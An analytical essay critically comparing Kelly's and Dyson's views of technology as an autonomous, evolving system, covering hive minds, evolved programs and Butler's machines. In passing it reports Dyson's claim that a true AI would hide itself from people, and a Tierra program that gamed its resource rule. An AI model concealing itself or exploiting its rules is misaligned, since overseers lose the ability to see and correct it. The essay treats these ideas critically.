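# George Dyson and Kevin Kelly on Technology as an Autonomous, Evolving System

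## Kelly's "Out of Control" (1994): hive minds and the surrender of control

Technology is autonomous to the degree that its course follows from its own dynamics and not from human choice. George Dyson and Kevin Kelly have argued for decades that this degree is high. Dyson, whom his publisher Macmillan describes as an independent historian of technology, took up the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's idea of evolving machines in "Darwin Among the Machines" (1997). Kelly co-founded the magazine Wired in 1993 and, according to his own biography, served as its executive editor for seven years. Both hold that technology as a whole evolves and that no person or institution directs it. But Kelly expects the result to be good on balance and accepts looser control in exchange for more capable systems, while Dyson describes a loss of human agency that may not end well.

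### Why machines should become more like organisms

Kelly made his case first, in *Out of Control* (1994). The book opens inside an airtight glass module, built to test living quarters for space, where plants and machinery together recycled Kelly's air, water and waste. Neither could have kept him alive without the other. Kelly sees the same union of living things and machines happening across the Earth on a great scale, though less visibly. He argues that people have made their surroundings so complicated that they must turn to biology to learn how to manage them.

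Kelly calls any lifelike complex system a "vivisystem", whether it was born, like a beehive, or made, like an evolving computer program. *Out of Control* gives vivisystems four features: no centre imposes control, the units act on their own, they are densely connected, and they influence one another in loops. Bottom-up control is order that arises from many local interactions instead of a central command. The opposite extreme is a clock or an assembly line, where each step sets off the next. Kelly grants that every real system mixes the two, and that nobody has worked out systematically how much each of the four features contributes. That gap matters for the rest of the argument because if most of the benefit came from the dense connections, for example, one could perhaps keep a controller at the centre and lose little.

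Kelly doubts that engineers can build these systems. He draws on the computer designer Danny Hillis, who held that there are two ways to make extremely complicated things, engineering and evolution, and that evolution will make the more complex ones. Most of Kelly's evidence comes from two experiments.

Tom Ray, a tropical plant ecologist, created Tierra, a computer world in which small self-copying programs vary and compete. According to *Out of Control*, Ray started it with an 80-byte program, the shortest he could write, and hoped that evolution might trim it to about 75 bytes. The next morning he found a 22-byte program. An MIT student who tried to reconstruct it by hand could not get below 31 bytes.

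*Out of Control* describes how Hillis tried to evolve more useful programs. He filled a machine of 64,000 processors with random programs and let the ones that best sorted a list of numbers reproduce. He then let the lists mutate too, so that they became harder to sort. This arms race sped up the evolution, and after 10,000 cycles it had produced a sorting program new to computer science, one step longer than the shortest that people had written.

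Kelly overstates Ray's result when he writes, "What humans can't engineer, evolution can". Ray's program beat Ray and one student, and Hillis's fell just short of the human record. In both tasks, a computer could also test the results instantly, which is hardly true of running an economy. Melanie Mitchell, who directed the Adaptive Computation Program at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, shared Kelly's belief that biologically inspired methods were the future of computing. But in her review of *Out of Control*, Mitchell (1995) called them "promising but not proven" and feared that an almost religious faith in evolution would lead to the kind of disappointment that artificial intelligence had already been through.

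For one of his longer runs, Ray changed the rules to give larger programs proportionally more computer time, to avoid favouring either large or small programs. A program of size 36 then evolved that doubled its calculated size to 72 and so received the computer time meant for a program that large. Kelly tells this as a story about ingenuity, but it also bears on control, because Ray's rule stopped doing what he intended.

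Kelly concludes in his summary of *Out of Control* that to harvest the power of organic machines, people must instil guidelines and self-governance in them and "relinquish some of our total control". He calls this "co-control", and his main example is the airliner. Engineers first asked pilots to watch over the autopilot, but found that people daydream when they have nothing to do. In the Airbus A320, introduced in 1988, the computer monitors the pilot instead. *Out of Control* reports that the computer will not bank the plane beyond 67 degrees and that pilots cannot override it, although British Airways crews flying Boeing 747s in 1989 had six times needed to override a mistaken cut in engine power. Kelly expected the computer to become a co-pilot, guided by a human. The example supports him less than he supposes, because engineers wrote the A320's limits as fixed rules, so the control that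 pilots lost went to the designers rather than to anything that had evolved.

### How a group decides without a leader

A hive mind is the coordinated, seemingly intelligent behaviour of a group of simple members with no leader. Kelly, who keeps bees, first illustrates it with a swarm looking for a new home. The queen does not choose the site; she follows the others out. *Out of Control* describes half a dozen scouts that inspect hollow trees and wall cavities, then return to the resting cluster and dance on its surface. They dance more vigorously for better sites. Other bees visit the sites with the liveliest dancers, and those that approve join the dance when they return. The added dancers attract more visitors, until dancers for one site dominate the cluster and the swarm flies there. The colony chooses among the sites without any individual comparing them, and hardly any bee apart from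 the scouts has seen more than one.

Ant colonies look even less coordinated up close. When a colony moves to a new nest, some workers carry the eggs there while others carry them back, yet the move still succeeds.

This is emergence, the appearance in a whole of behaviour that none of its parts has and that is hard to predict from the parts. Kelly notes that a single bee has a memory of six days and the hive one of three months, twice the life of an average bee. He concludes that nobody can infer the higher level from the lower by mathematics, physics or any other means, and he regards this as a law of all vivisystems. In his view, the hive's behaviour is latent in the bee, but it depends on so many interactions that the only sure way to discover it is to put the bees together and watch what happens.

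Kelly discusses a simulation in which the computer scientist Craig Reynolds gave each bird three rules, which were to avoid bumping into the others, keep up with its neighbours and not stray too far. The birds flocked convincingly enough for film-makers to use the method for the bats in *Batman Returns*. Kelly's point is that few people would foresee a flock from those rules without running them. But *Out of Control* also records that Reynolds could adjust the strength of each rule to make the flock resemble sparrows or fish. One can learn to steer a system by running it many times and changing one thing at a time. Unpredictability from first principles is therefore a weaker obstacle to control than Kelly's law suggests, at least where repeated trials are practical.

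The chapter's main example is a 1991 experiment in Las Vegas, where just under 5,000 people at a computer graphics conference sat in a dark hall, each holding a cardboard wand with one red side and one green. A camera scanned the hall, and software by the graphics specialist Loren Carpenter showed each wand as a dot on a large screen and counted the colours. Carpenter started Pong, an early video game of table tennis. Each half of the hall controlled the paddle on its side. Red moved the paddle up, green moved it down, and the paddle followed the average. The crowd played reasonably well, and when Carpenter sped up the ball, it adjusted within a second or two. He then drew a circle on a map of the seats and asked for a green "5" inside it, and the crowd formed the figure although nobody had assigned places.

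Finally he gave them a flight simulator, with the left half of the crowd controlling roll and the right half controlling pitch. This went worse because the plane responded to each command only after a delay, so the crowd kept overcorrecting. Two approaches to the runway failed, and Kelly reports no landing. The crowd pulled up before crashing each time, and on the second climb it rolled the plane through a full circle and applauded.

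Kelly takes the episode as evidence that a mob can steer without anyone in charge. It can when feedback is fast and an average is good enough, but he concedes that touchdown leaves "no room for averages". He writes that the crowd decided "without lateral communication", but a few lines earlier he describes factions shouting colours across the hall. The players could also see a picture of the whole group, which, he points out, birds cannot. And although nobody directed the steering, Carpenter chose the games, divided the hall and fixed the averaging rule.

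### What swarms do well and badly

In *Out of Control*, Kelly lists five advantages and five drawbacks of swarms. They adapt to new conditions, evolve, survive the failure of their parts, grow without a fixed limit and produce novelty. But they waste resources through duplication, and they take time to start up because every layer has to settle before the next can work. People also cannot predict a swarm, understand it or fully control it.

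Kelly writes, "Wherever the word 'emergent' appears, there disappears human control." People can still steer such a system as a shepherd steers a flock, by applying force at a few crucial points and turning its own tendencies to a new use. A shepherd sends in a dog, for example, because sheep fear wolves. Kelly remarks that unpredictable emergent novelty is fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in air traffic control. More fundamentally, he argues that in a web where A affects B and B affects A, the credit for any event spreads so widely that its trigger becomes "essentially unknowable". People can grow and improve tomatoes without knowing how a tomato cell works. But he adds that they remain responsible for the system, so understanding it "would sure help".

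Mitchell's review is the most damaging on this point. She saw no reason to think that "lateral" causality differs from the ordinary kind. She also found it paradoxically anti-scientific for a book about complex systems to suggest that life emerges from networks in a way beyond understanding, since the goal of science is to find the mechanisms. She rewrote one of Kelly's rhapsodies on "the Net" to say that networks have many connected parts and that their behaviour is generally difficult to analyse mathematically. Kelly's practical advice still holds under this description, because an operator who cannot analyse a system in time has to manage it like a shepherd anyway. But the description no longer supports his claim that swarms by their nature require makers to surrender control. If the difficulty lies in the state of the mathematics instead, makers can give up less control as the science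 improves.

Kelly's practical advice is more moderate than his slogans. He recommends "good old clockware" for jobs that demand supreme control, "swarmware" for those that demand supreme adaptability, and a hybrid for most jobs. He bet that with autonomous robots, people would give up some adaptability to keep them from "going off on their own beyond our full control". Makers therefore choose case by case how much control to surrender. Kelly's advice doesn't explain how they could keep that choice when competitors accept less control for more capability.

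### The nine laws

The last chapter of *Out of Control* condenses the book into "The Nine Laws of God", rules for making something complex out of almost nothing. Kelly states them as slogans, which mean roughly the following.

| Kelly's law | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Distribute being | Spread the system over many small units |
| Control from the bottom up | Let order come from local acts, not from a command centre |
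| Cultivate increasing returns | Let each success make the next one likelier |
| Grow by chunking | Start with something simple that works, then add modules |
| Maximize the fringes | Keep variety at the edges, where most innovations begin |
| Honor your errors | Make trial and error part of the process |
| Pursue no optima; have multiple goals | Settle for "good enough" on many counts at once |
| Seek persistent disequilibrium | Stay between rigidity and chaos |
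| Change changes itself | Let the rules of change change too |

The second law explains the book's title. In a dense network everything happens at once, and fast-moving problems bypass a central authority, so under rapid and varied change "only a mob can steer". Growing by chunking suits a cautious maker better, since each module can be tested against the others before more are added. Kelly insists that attempts to install a complex organisation all at once lead to failure. Honouring errors takes more nerve. It suits a system in which small failures stay small, but not one in which a single failure is fatal, such as a plane coming in to land. Multiple goals also weaken control, because nobody can hold the system to one purpose or say afterwards exactly why it survived.

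The ninth law has the largest consequences. If interactions at the bottom alter the rules, then a maker who relies on rules instead of giving orders cannot count on those rules staying the same. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to instil guidelines in organic machines and then let go. Ray's size-doubling program is a small example of the problem, although only the rule's effect changed in that case.

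Mitchell thought the nine principles summarised some nice observations but belonged to "a rather vague god", and this seems right. They are closer to rules of thumb than to laws, since a builder can't use them to work out how much disequilibrium to seek or which errors to honour.

### Neural networks and the wrong title

In 1994 Kelly was lukewarm about neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He wrote in *Out of Control* that they had achieved "only limited success" and that the dream that reason would assemble itself in a large enough network had "vanished as soon as they tried it". In *Still Out of Control*, his 2026 essay looking back on the book, he called neural networks "the prime example of bottom-up, distributed, decentralized, emergent systems" and said he would give them several chapters if he were writing the book now. He held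 this view before chatbots became popular, since the passage already appears in the version of the essay he posted in 2021 on his blog, The Technium.

Large language models fit Kelly's ideas only in part. No programmer writes down what a model will answer; its abilities lie in the pattern of a vast number of connections, and its makers learn what it can do largely by running it. But training adjusts all the connections to reduce a measure of error that the engineers have chosen, which looks a good deal like pursuing an optimum from above. The breakthrough also didn't come from artificial evolution, which Kelly's summary calls the "most potent force in technology". Kelly admits in the essay that little else has progressed. People still lack a working measure of complexity and a framework for artificial life, and they do not know how to build systems that raise their own complexity, although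 an AI that makes itself smarter seems to Kelly to be close. In the early 1990s he would have guessed that at least one of these problems would be solved by now. He maintains that the nine principles "really do work" and points to Wikipedia. A list of successes is weak evidence for rules this loose, since he does not say what failure would count against them.

Kelly most regrets the title. He writes that it has "a negative vibe", and that the book was less about losing control than about "a new kind of para-control", decentralised power and the good things that come from complex systems. He does not define para-control, but the closest things to it in the book are the shepherd and the co-pilot. He does not express regret about the title in the 2021 version.

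The 1994 text only partly supports him. *Out of Control* warned that as people wire themselves into a hive-like network, things will emerge that they "don't expect, don't understand, can't control, or don't even perceive", and it called this a drawback that comes with any hive mind. In another passage, which Elon University keeps in a database of early predictions, the book describes the actions of a coming "global mind" as "out of our control and beyond our understanding". What Kelly says about gaining power fits the shepherd, who stands outside the flock and can see where it is going, but in these passages people are inside the network, like the bees.

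## Dyson's "Darwin Among the Machines" (1997): intelligence evolving in networks

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Dyson argues that an intelligence is evolving in the worldwide network of computers and their users without anyone designing it, and that it may exist on a scale people cannot recognise. He describes people and microprocessors as forming "a complex collective organism composed of individual intelligences" (quoted in Salon, 1997). He took his title and much of his reasoning from a letter that Samuel Butler, later a novelist, sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

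### Butler's machines

Butler's letter, collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, traces machines from the lever to the machinery of the steamship *Great Eastern* and asks where such rapid development is heading. He argues that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People keep and improve the useful machines and drop the rest, so clocks might one day go extinct as watches replace them. Butler expects machines to succeed humanity and to treat people well, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines will still need someone to build, feed and repair them. He closes by calling for the destruction of every machine and adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved.

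Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a country that destroyed its more advanced machines and summarises the treatise that persuaded people to do it. The treatise answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce without people by comparing them to red clover, which cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. Nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, because the bee is part of it, and people could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

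The treatise also disputes the view that people will always be the masters because they scrap any machine that fails to serve them. Machines cannot struggle with one another, so people do it for them, and anyone who fails to replace worse machines with better ones falls behind competitors. The servant thus "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Kelly advises makers to choose case by case how much control to keep, but his advice leaves out this competitive pressure. A maker may be free to refuse a machine and still lose ground by refusing it. The argument does not rule out collective refusal, which the Erewhonians achieved, though in a civil war that is said to have halved the population.

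Butler himself called the theory "obviously absurd" in *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Charles Darwin, and wrote that he had meant to show how plausible an absurd proposition can look with "a little ingenuity and distortion". A joke can contain a good argument, but this one was about arguing from analogy, which is also Dyson's method. Butler's later writing gives Dyson some support. Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, a selection from the book on the website Edge, quotes Butler's recollection from 1880 that he had asked himself whether life might be only a very intricate mechanism. If it is, a sufficiently intricate machine could count as living. Dyson also adopts Butler's claim that evolution has its own intelligence, at the level of the species, which is neither blind luck nor God's plan. For a mechanism, he turns to some nearly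 forgotten computer experiments.

### Numbers that copied themselves

Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician, came to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953. John von Neumann's group had built a fast electronic computer there, which had run a thermonuclear calculation for about 60 days in 1951. Barricelli used it to study symbiogenesis, in which simpler organisms, or codes, merge to form more complex ones. He laid out a ring of 512 cells in the machine's memory, which held about five kilobytes. Each cell was empty or held a number, and he chose the first numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck.

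Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, replicated Barricelli's experiments and explained the rules. In each generation, a number moves by its own value, so a 3 goes three cells to the right and a −3 three cells to the left. If its new cell held another number in the previous generation, it also makes a second copy, which moves from the first number's original cell by the value of the other number. If two different numbers land in the same cell, a separate "mutation rule" settles the collision, for example by adding them together or deleting both.

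Suppose that a row contains only a 3 in cell 1 and a 1 in cell 4.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | | | 1 | | | | | | |
| Second | | 3 | | 3 | 1 | | | | | |
| Third | | | 3 | | 3 | 1 | 3 | | | |
| Fourth | | | | 3 | | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The 3 moves from cell 1 to cell 4. The old row had a 1 there, so a second 3 appears one cell to the right of where the first started, in cell 2. The 1 moves to cell 5, which was empty, so it is not copied yet. Two generations later it lands on a 3 in cell 7, and a second 1 appears in cell 9. By then there are four 3s and two 1s. Each number needs a different one to multiply. A 3 alone would have travelled along the row forever without multiplying, and another 3 in cell 4 would not have helped, because both copies would have landed in the same cell.

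Barricelli's runs produced larger coalitions of this kind, which he called symbioorganisms. One was the sequence 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty. If repeats of it fill the row, the rules reproduce the sequence three cells to the left.

In runs of more than 5,000 generations, Barricelli saw coalitions exchange numbers, much as parents mix their genes, and repair themselves after he removed some of their numbers at random. Most of the new varieties that spread came from these exchanges, not mutations. He also saw parasites, often a single number, that multiplied faster than the complex patterns and stopped evolution. Without parasites, one primitive variety could fill the whole ring within a few hundred generations, after which nothing changed. Barricelli limited the parasites to one reproduction per generation. To break the uniformity, he used different mutation rules in different parts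 of the ring and swapped segments between parallel runs every 200 or 500 generations.

Barricelli concluded that mutation and selection alone could not explain evolution, but his experiments do not establish this. *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026), a posthumous English translation of his first paper on the experiments, states in its abstract that the reproduction rules make symbiosis "necessary". The runs therefore show what cooperation can produce where nothing multiplies without it, but not that evolution elsewhere needs it. They also only partly support the idea of order without a designer. Nobody designed the patterns, but Barricelli kept adjusting the world in which they formed, and it stagnated without his adjustments.

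Barricelli later had the numbers play a board game called Tac-Tix. When two symbioorganisms competed for the same place, they played using strategies supplied by their numbers, and the winner reproduced. By 1963, on a large computer at Manchester University, they briefly played as well as a human beginner, then stopped improving. Barricelli attributed this to restrictions on the instructions and machine time they could use. Dyson thought it was important that the numbers had begun to act on something besides other numbers, as genes do when they build a body.

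### From merging numbers to merging programs

The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky named symbiogenesis in 1909. Lichens, which are partnerships of algae and fungi, were a familiar model, and the biologist Lynn Margulis later made the idea respectable by arguing that parts of complex cells had once been free-living bacteria. Dyson defends symbiogenesis by arguing from probability that it is easier to form a sentence by combining words than by combining letters. There are about 10³⁵ possible strings of 25 letters, but only 10¹⁵ possible strings of five words from a list of 1,000 five-letter words. Merging shortens the search, provided that something has already produced useful words.

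Dyson thinks software has grown in this way. The elementary instructions of the first computers combined into subroutines, short routines that many programs can share, and subroutines combined into languages and operating systems. Programs then spread by floppy disk and later through networks, while people copied, combined, borrowed and stole code. Successful code survived as companies came and went. Hardware and software also depended on each other. Dyson quotes John Backus, the principal author of the programming language Fortran, who observed that the success of some programming systems depended on how many machines would run them. Machines in turn had to run the languages people were using.

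This history is good evidence of merging and mutual dependence, but weaker evidence that design was absent. Dyson writes that operating systems "had evolved" by the 1960s, but also that IBM's OS/360 took five thousand programmer-years to write and debug. Programmers knew what each subroutine was for when they combined it with others, but nobody knew this about the numbers in Barricelli's ring.

### Is the evolution only a metaphor?

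Dyson himself raises the objection that people design software, copy it and decide what to keep, whereas organisms reproduce on their own and are selected by their surroundings. He replies that a program corresponds to a DNA molecule, not an organism. DNA does not copy itself unaided either. A cell copies it, and the DNA helps to build the next cell. Dyson's father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had proposed that life began twice, with cells that could feed but not copy themselves exactly and with molecules that could copy themselves but not feed. George Dyson sees a similar division between hardware and code. In his view, a program is therefore more like a gene because it needs a computer to run it and people to spread it.

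Dyson argues that strings of code literally replicate and change over time, but he does not claim that they are alive. Each time someone clicks on a link, for example, they copy the code behind it. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, published on Edge in 2012, he insisted that the digital universe is "not a metaphor" but a physical reality. When Kelly interviewed him for Wired the same year, in a conversation that a forum user reposted as *awesome interview*, Dyson said that digital organisms were not necessarily "any more alive than a phone book".

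The reply deals well with copying. Evolution in code can also happen without anyone choosing the winners, which supports the reply. Ashford and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in which random programs interacted and self-copying ones emerged although nobody had set a goal. Most software does not arise that way, and Dyson's comparison with DNA does not address selection by people. Technology selected by people can still literally be said to evolve, as pigeons do under a breeder. But a breeder can decide to breed for something else, so showing that technology evolves is not enough to show that it is autonomous. For that, Dyson needs Butler's argument about competition, which his history of programs and machines that succeeded only together supports better than the comparison with DNA does.

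### A mind that its parts cannot see

Something can evolve without being intelligent. Dyson connects evolution to intelligence through Barricelli, who considered the ability to solve problems the primary element of intelligence and saw a species as a collective mechanism for solving them. In 1963 Barricelli pointed out that nobody calls a person unintelligent just because a single neuron needs no intelligence to do its job. Dyson argues that a computer network, likewise, could be intelligent even if its individual machines don't act intelligently.

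That is correct, but it only removes a reason for doubt. Positive evidence would be the network solving a problem that no person had set, and the people in the network might be badly placed to notice this. Dyson later made the idea even harder to test when he told Five Books that a true artificial intelligence "would be smart enough not to reveal itself to us". If so, an absence of signs could never count against him. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among the Machines*, admired the history and found the thesis plausible, but complained that Dyson's reflections on it were brief, "sometimes oracular" and not closely tied to the evidence. He would have liked Dyson to argue the thesis as carefully as he tells the history.

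Dyson's thesis is close to that of *Out of Control*, in which Kelly also expects distributed intelligence to emerge, as in a hive mind, and evolution to go further than design can. Kelly draws on biology and on the work of engineers who deliberately evolved programs, and he turns the results into rules for builders. Dyson describes people who built computers for other purposes, such as bomb calculations, and started something they had not planned. Kelly's builders can therefore try to steer the system as a shepherd would, while Dyson's people are more like neurons within it. Kelly's main examples of evolution work by variation and competition, but Dyson attributes most of evolution to merging, which makes it harder to say where the machines end and the people begin.

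### Three players at the table

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Dyson (1998, British edition) pictures evolution as a game with "three players at the table: human beings, nature, and machines". He says he is "firmly on the side of nature" but suspects that nature is "on the side of machines".

Dyson treats nature as a player in the game, rather than as the table or the rules. He also counts human beings as a separate player, which is odd in a book meant to dissolve the boundary between biology and technology. He sides with nature rather than people, but he suspects that nature is on the side of the machines. If he is right, he is on their side too, whether he likes it or not. Dyson offers no proof of this and says only that he "suspects" it. Edge's founder John Brockman dropped that qualification in his introduction to the 1997 selection, where he wrote that Dyson "finds" nature to be on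 the side of the machines.

The image of nature taking sides makes most sense as a claim about selection, which favours whatever persists and spreads, and code spreads faster than people do. But selection can favour a partnership just as well, and symbiogenesis gives a reason to expect one. At the end of the Edge selection, Dyson asks whether genes are learning to manipulate bits or bits are learning to manipulate genes, and answers "both", as algae and fungi became lichen. He never quite chooses between this picture and that of players at a table, who can win at one another's expense. The two pictures imply different things about control, because a rival might still leave the table, but a partner in a lichen cannot leave without destroying the whole.

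### What machines that think might cost

By 2005 Dyson saw the partnership as less equal. He wrote on Edge that people were becoming "the unpredictable but statistically critical synapses" of a vast network, and asked whether the resulting mind would belong to them or to something else. In *Turing's Cathedral*, an essay about a visit to Google, Dyson (2005) recalls a host saying that the company was scanning books "to be read by an AI" rather than by people.

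*Turing's Cathedral* (Dyson, 2012), a history of the Princeton computer that shares the essay's title, explains how people can become parts of a machine. A search engine follows fixed instructions except where people choose which results are meaningful and click on them. Each click adds slightly to the knowledge stored in the engine. Dyson also describes how codes gained almost unlimited resources by representing the things people value most, such as music, friendship, money and sex. People willingly supplied the machines and electricity. Dyson concludes that the evolution of codes now drives evolution in the physical world, whereas the influence used to run the other way.

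Dyson poses the consequences for people as questions. In a passage in Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes*, he asks whether people use computers to improve and copy their own genetic code, or whether computers are optimising that code, "and our way of thinking", so that people will be better at copying them. *Is the Internet Changing the Way We Think?*, a forum post, quotes him as asking more bluntly, "what if the cost of machines that think is people who don't?"

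These questions extend Butler's argument from labour to thought. The servant becomes master by being useful, without anyone deciding to hand over control. But Dyson gives no measure of whether people actually think less, and his search engine is partly a counterexample. It learns from clicks only as long as they reflect some judgement, so it would have nothing left to learn if people stopped thinking altogether. A more modest worry remains, which is that people, like Butler's horses and dogs, might keep the abilities the system uses, such as telling a good result from a bad one, and gradually lose the others.

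## Kelly's "What Technology Wants" (2010): the technium and whether it is good for us

Dyson asks what people might lose because of thinking machines, but he does not weigh the losses against the benefits. Kelly (2010) tries to do this in *What Technology Wants*. He argues that technology as a whole has tendencies of its own and that the main line of its development is inevitable. He also thinks the result is good on balance, but only slightly.

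### The technium and its wants

Kelly uses "technium" to mean the self-reinforcing system of all technologies and the culture and institutions that produce them. It covers law, art and philosophical ideas as well as machines and software, so it includes the patent system along with the inventions patented. Its parts depend on one another. For example, making a hammer's handle requires a saw, and making a saw's blade requires a hammer.

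When Kelly says that this system "wants" something, he means that it tends in some direction, not that it has conscious desires. In *What Technology Wants* (Kelly and Myers, 2010), the transcript of his launch-day talk at the Carnegie Council, he compares it to a plant leaning towards the light. He also describes a robot that looked for a power socket when its battery ran low and went around him when he stood in the way. Programmers had given the robot that goal, but Kelly thinks the technium has acquired tendencies that nobody gave it, above all to keep itself going and to grow.

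Kelly treats autonomy as a matter of degree and lists five signs of it: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, control of one's own goals and self-improvement. He admits that no technological system shows all five. Drones can steer themselves but not repair themselves, and computer viruses copy themselves but do not improve themselves. His weakest evidence is that researchers cannot trace a few percent of the altered bits in internet traffic to any known cause. He infers that "the technium is whispering to itself", but the lack of a known cause does not show that the technium altered the bits.

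In an essay republished on the website Next Nature, Kelly argues that technology can have its own agenda even though it would stop without people. Human minds would also die without animal bodies, he says, yet they pursue aims that the rest of biology does not. This shows that a dependent system can have an agenda, but not that the technium has one. As evidence that it does, Kelly points to a feedback loop in which technology makes people richer, and they use the extra money and leisure to consume more technology. He calls people the "sex organs" of technology, much as Butler compared them to the bee that fertilises clover. But each step of the loop depends on somebody deciding to buy or build something, so it could equally describe people getting what they want. A technology that kept spreading against people's wishes would be better evidence.

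The historian of technology David Nye, writing in American Scientist (2011), objects that a tool is inert until people decide whether and how to use it. That is true of each tool, but Kelly's claim is about the whole system of technology. Even the critic Evgeny Morozov, in The New Republic's *A Severe Maverick Complex*, grants that a system can have tendencies of its own, as when markets "want" things that no participant wants. Nye's better objection is that the term "technium" covers almost everything and so defines nothing. Morozov adds that the idea of autonomous technology is old. The French thinker Jacques Ellul had already used simultaneous inventions to argue for it, and he found the prospect terrifying, so one can accept Kelly's claim about autonomy without sharing his optimism.

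### Are inventions inevitable?

Kelly's case for inevitability begins with what biologists call convergence, the separate evolution of similar traits in different species. Venomous stings, for example, evolved at least twelve times, in creatures as different as the jellyfish, the snake and the male platypus. Kelly explains convergence partly by physics and chemistry, which rule out most imaginable bodies, and partly by self-organisation, the tendency of complex networks of genes to settle into a few patterns. Together, these two causes make up one of three forces that he thinks shape both life and technology.

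| Force | In living things | In technology |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Physics and self-organisation favour certain forms, such as eyes | They favour certain inventions, such as electric motors |
| Historical | Past accidents limit what can evolve next | Earlier inventions shape later ones, as highways shaped the effects of air conditioning |
| Functional (life) or intentional (technology) | Natural selection keeps what works | People choose what to use and how |

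The last row leaves room for human control. Kelly thinks telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. Similarly, he thinks an industrial society must have mass education but can design it to favour equality or excellence. But he gives no way to weigh the three forces, and elsewhere he suggests that the human mind may be the weakest influence on the technium.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, who reviewed the book for the New York Times under the title "Better All the Time", rejects Kelly's biological argument. In *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he objects that Kelly has evolution striving towards complexity and beauty when it has no inherent direction. He points out in the review that fleas and tapeworms became simpler. According to Coyne, Kelly blurted out "Well, they're wrong!" when the moderator of a public talk told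 him that most biologists disagreed with him.

In the book, Kelly is more careful and admits that his view is far from orthodox. He relies partly on the work of the biologist Richard Lenski, who bred bacteria in separate containers for 40,000 generations and found that they developed similar traits. But the bacteria started out identical and lived in the same conditions. Lenski's work shows that evolution can repeat itself, not that it progresses. Coyne's objection therefore applies most strongly to Kelly's belief that technology continues an upward path begun by life, and less to his claim that inventions are inevitable, which has separate evidence.

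Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876. Inventors who follow the same news may influence or copy one another, so Kelly's best case comes from wartime, when secrecy kept researchers apart. Six teams, one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union and three in the United States, independently worked out the "four-factor formula" for a nuclear chain reaction. In modern notation it reads:

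k = η × f × p × ε

Here k is the number of neutrons in one generation of the reaction for each neutron in the previous one, if none leak out. η is the number of new neutrons for each slow neutron that the fuel absorbs, and f is the share of all absorbed slow neutrons that the fuel absorbs. p is the share of neutrons that slow down without being captured on the way, and ε raises k slightly to account for atoms that fast neutrons split. The reaction can sustain itself only if k is at least 1. Strictly, the formula describes a reactor, which can produce plutonium for a bomb, although Kelly calls it a formula for making a bomb.

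The physicist Spencer Weart compared the teams' results. The teams used different notation and emphasised different factors. Four treated the formula as mere theory, and only two used it in their experiments. One of those two built a bomb. Kelly concludes that the abstract formula was inevitable but the way each team expressed and used it was not.

This is good evidence that a discovery becomes likely once the steps before it are common knowledge. It does not show that the whole path was fixed, because the teams all started from physics that scientists had published openly before the war. Only one of the six teams with the formula had a bomb, which suggests that people keep some control over whether a discovery is put to use. Kelly's friend Danny Hillis estimates that of perhaps 10,000 people who think of an invention, one gets the world to adopt it. Kelly infers that somebody will always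 succeed. That is plausible for the light bulb, which had 23 inventors before Edison, but less so for a project that needs the resources of a state.

To test the longer path, Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions appeared in three separate regions of the world. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere, and 0.85 when they included the Americas. Kelly wrongly says that anything above 0.5 is better than random. Unrelated sequences would average about 0, but his figures are still high. The larger problem is that the list includes only inventions that arose in all three regions, so it leaves out those that arose just once. Some of the order is also logically necessary, since weaving cloth requires thread.

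Collins, in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, adds that even true convergence may mislead. Inventors who start from similar places may all arrive at the nearest good solution and never learn whether a better one exists.

Nye asks why, if the sequence of inventions is inevitable, the Mayans, Aztecs and Incas never developed the wheel. Archaeologists have found small wheeled figures from ancient Mexico, so people there did think of the wheel, though they did not build carts. Kelly could count the idea as inevitable and the carts as a detail, but almost any history would fit his theory if he described inventions that abstractly.

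Kelly's last kind of evidence is progress that seems hard to stop, such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. Gordon Moore came to think that the law held because the industry believed in it and worked to meet it. In the launch-day talk, Kelly answers that computing power was growing along a similar curve before anybody noticed, and that chips would probably have followed it even in Stalinist Russia. The claim about Russia can't be tested, and growth that began without the belief may still have come to depend on it.

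### A small surplus of good

A technology can be inevitable without being good. Nye thinks one could argue just as plausibly that technology wants to dominate or eliminate people. Kelly conceded to his Carnegie Council audience that about half of what technology brings is bad. But a new technology that people can use for good or harm also gives them a choice they did not have before, and he counts that choice as a small good. If people create a tenth of a percent more than they destroy each year, he says, the surplus will compound over the centuries into civilisation.

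A gain of 0.1 percent a year does add up, turning 100 units of good into about 110 after a century and 272 after a thousand years. But the figure is only an illustration, and Kelly does not say how anyone would measure it. The argument also depends heavily on avoiding disasters, because at this rate a single catastrophe that destroyed half of everything would wipe out almost 700 years of gains, and a worse one might leave nothing to compound.

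Kelly values choices because they let people use their talents. He says Mozart's genius would have been lost if nobody had invented the piano or the symphony, so people have an obligation to create more technology for those whose talents still lack a tool. Morozov, in The New Republic, asks whose choices are growing. Mobile phones gave corrupt policemen in Kenya a new way to take bribes, which increased their options but harmed everyone else.

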